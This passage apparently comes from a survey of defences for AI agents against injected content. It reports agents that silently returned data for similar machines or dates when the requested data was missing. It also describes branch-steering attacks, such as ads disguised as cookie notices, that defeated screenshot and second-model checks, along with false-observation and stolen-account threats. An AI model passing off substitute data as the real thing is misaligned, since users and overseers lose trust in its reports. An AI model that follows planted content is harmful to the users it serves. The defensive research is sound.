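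*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a planner that asks the user for any security-critical value that neither she nor an authorised source has supplied, and trusts her answer only for that request. In the invoice example, she would confirm the account number herself. This works only if she checks the number somewhere other than the invoice.

### Harm through text and false observations

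A stranger's email can do harm without triggering any tool call. If the quarantined model's summary includes a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank details, the user may believe it and make the payment herself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss, where text in the calendar can change the entire message but not its recipient.

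False information can also push an agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, and an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicks on it and reaches the attacker's website while still following its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, and built attacks that exposed weaknesses in both. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* instead restricts the websites and tools available in each branch, which limits the damage if the agent takes the wrong one.

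Sometimes there is no attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for similar machines or dates when they could not find data for the ones requested. The parent agent had written its program before the answer came back, and carried on with the wrong data.

### Stolen accounts

A fixed account ID proves which account sent a message, but not that the account's owner wrote it. If a thief takes over the user's account and sends a request, the software will correctly record that it came from that account. CaMeL will make a plan from the thief's request, and every check on its source will pass. *Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft and reuse as a threat separate from the confused deputy.

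A thief can do less with a credential that expires quickly and covers only one task. SecureClaw also ties each approval to one exact request and rejects any attempt to reuse it. These measures help against a stolen token, but a thief who controls the whole account can make a new request. The owner then needs a way to prove who they are without that account, and to stop any agent already working for the thief. Doug and Mira had no reliable way to check a claim to be the owner.

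### Policies that people write and approvals that people give

None of these designs can decide by itself which information flows a user would want. Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's policies off partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. Garby and colleagues' proof applies only if a developer labels data sources correctly and puts checks on every sensitive tool. A planner that endorses too much can also undo the protection. Ma and Schmid do not claim that their policy allows only what the user meant, since a coarse rule may permit an action on the wrong file or for the wrong person.

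Developers can instead have the agent ask for approval whenever a rule doesn't settle the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even attentive people may do so, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), because the information needed to judge an action may not appear in the action itself. A request to email a file to an accountant looks ordinary unless the user learns that a stranger's message supplied the accountant's address. The paper therefore proposes showing people where the data came from so that they can check it.

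Provenance can also reduce the number of approval requests. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command line for agents that labels files and keeps the labels between sessions. It needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-type task than a conventional sandbox, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Those figures assume an ideal approver, and the approvals in *Bounded Agents* were simulated too. Neither result measures how often real users would approve a stranger's request after a long series of sensible ones.
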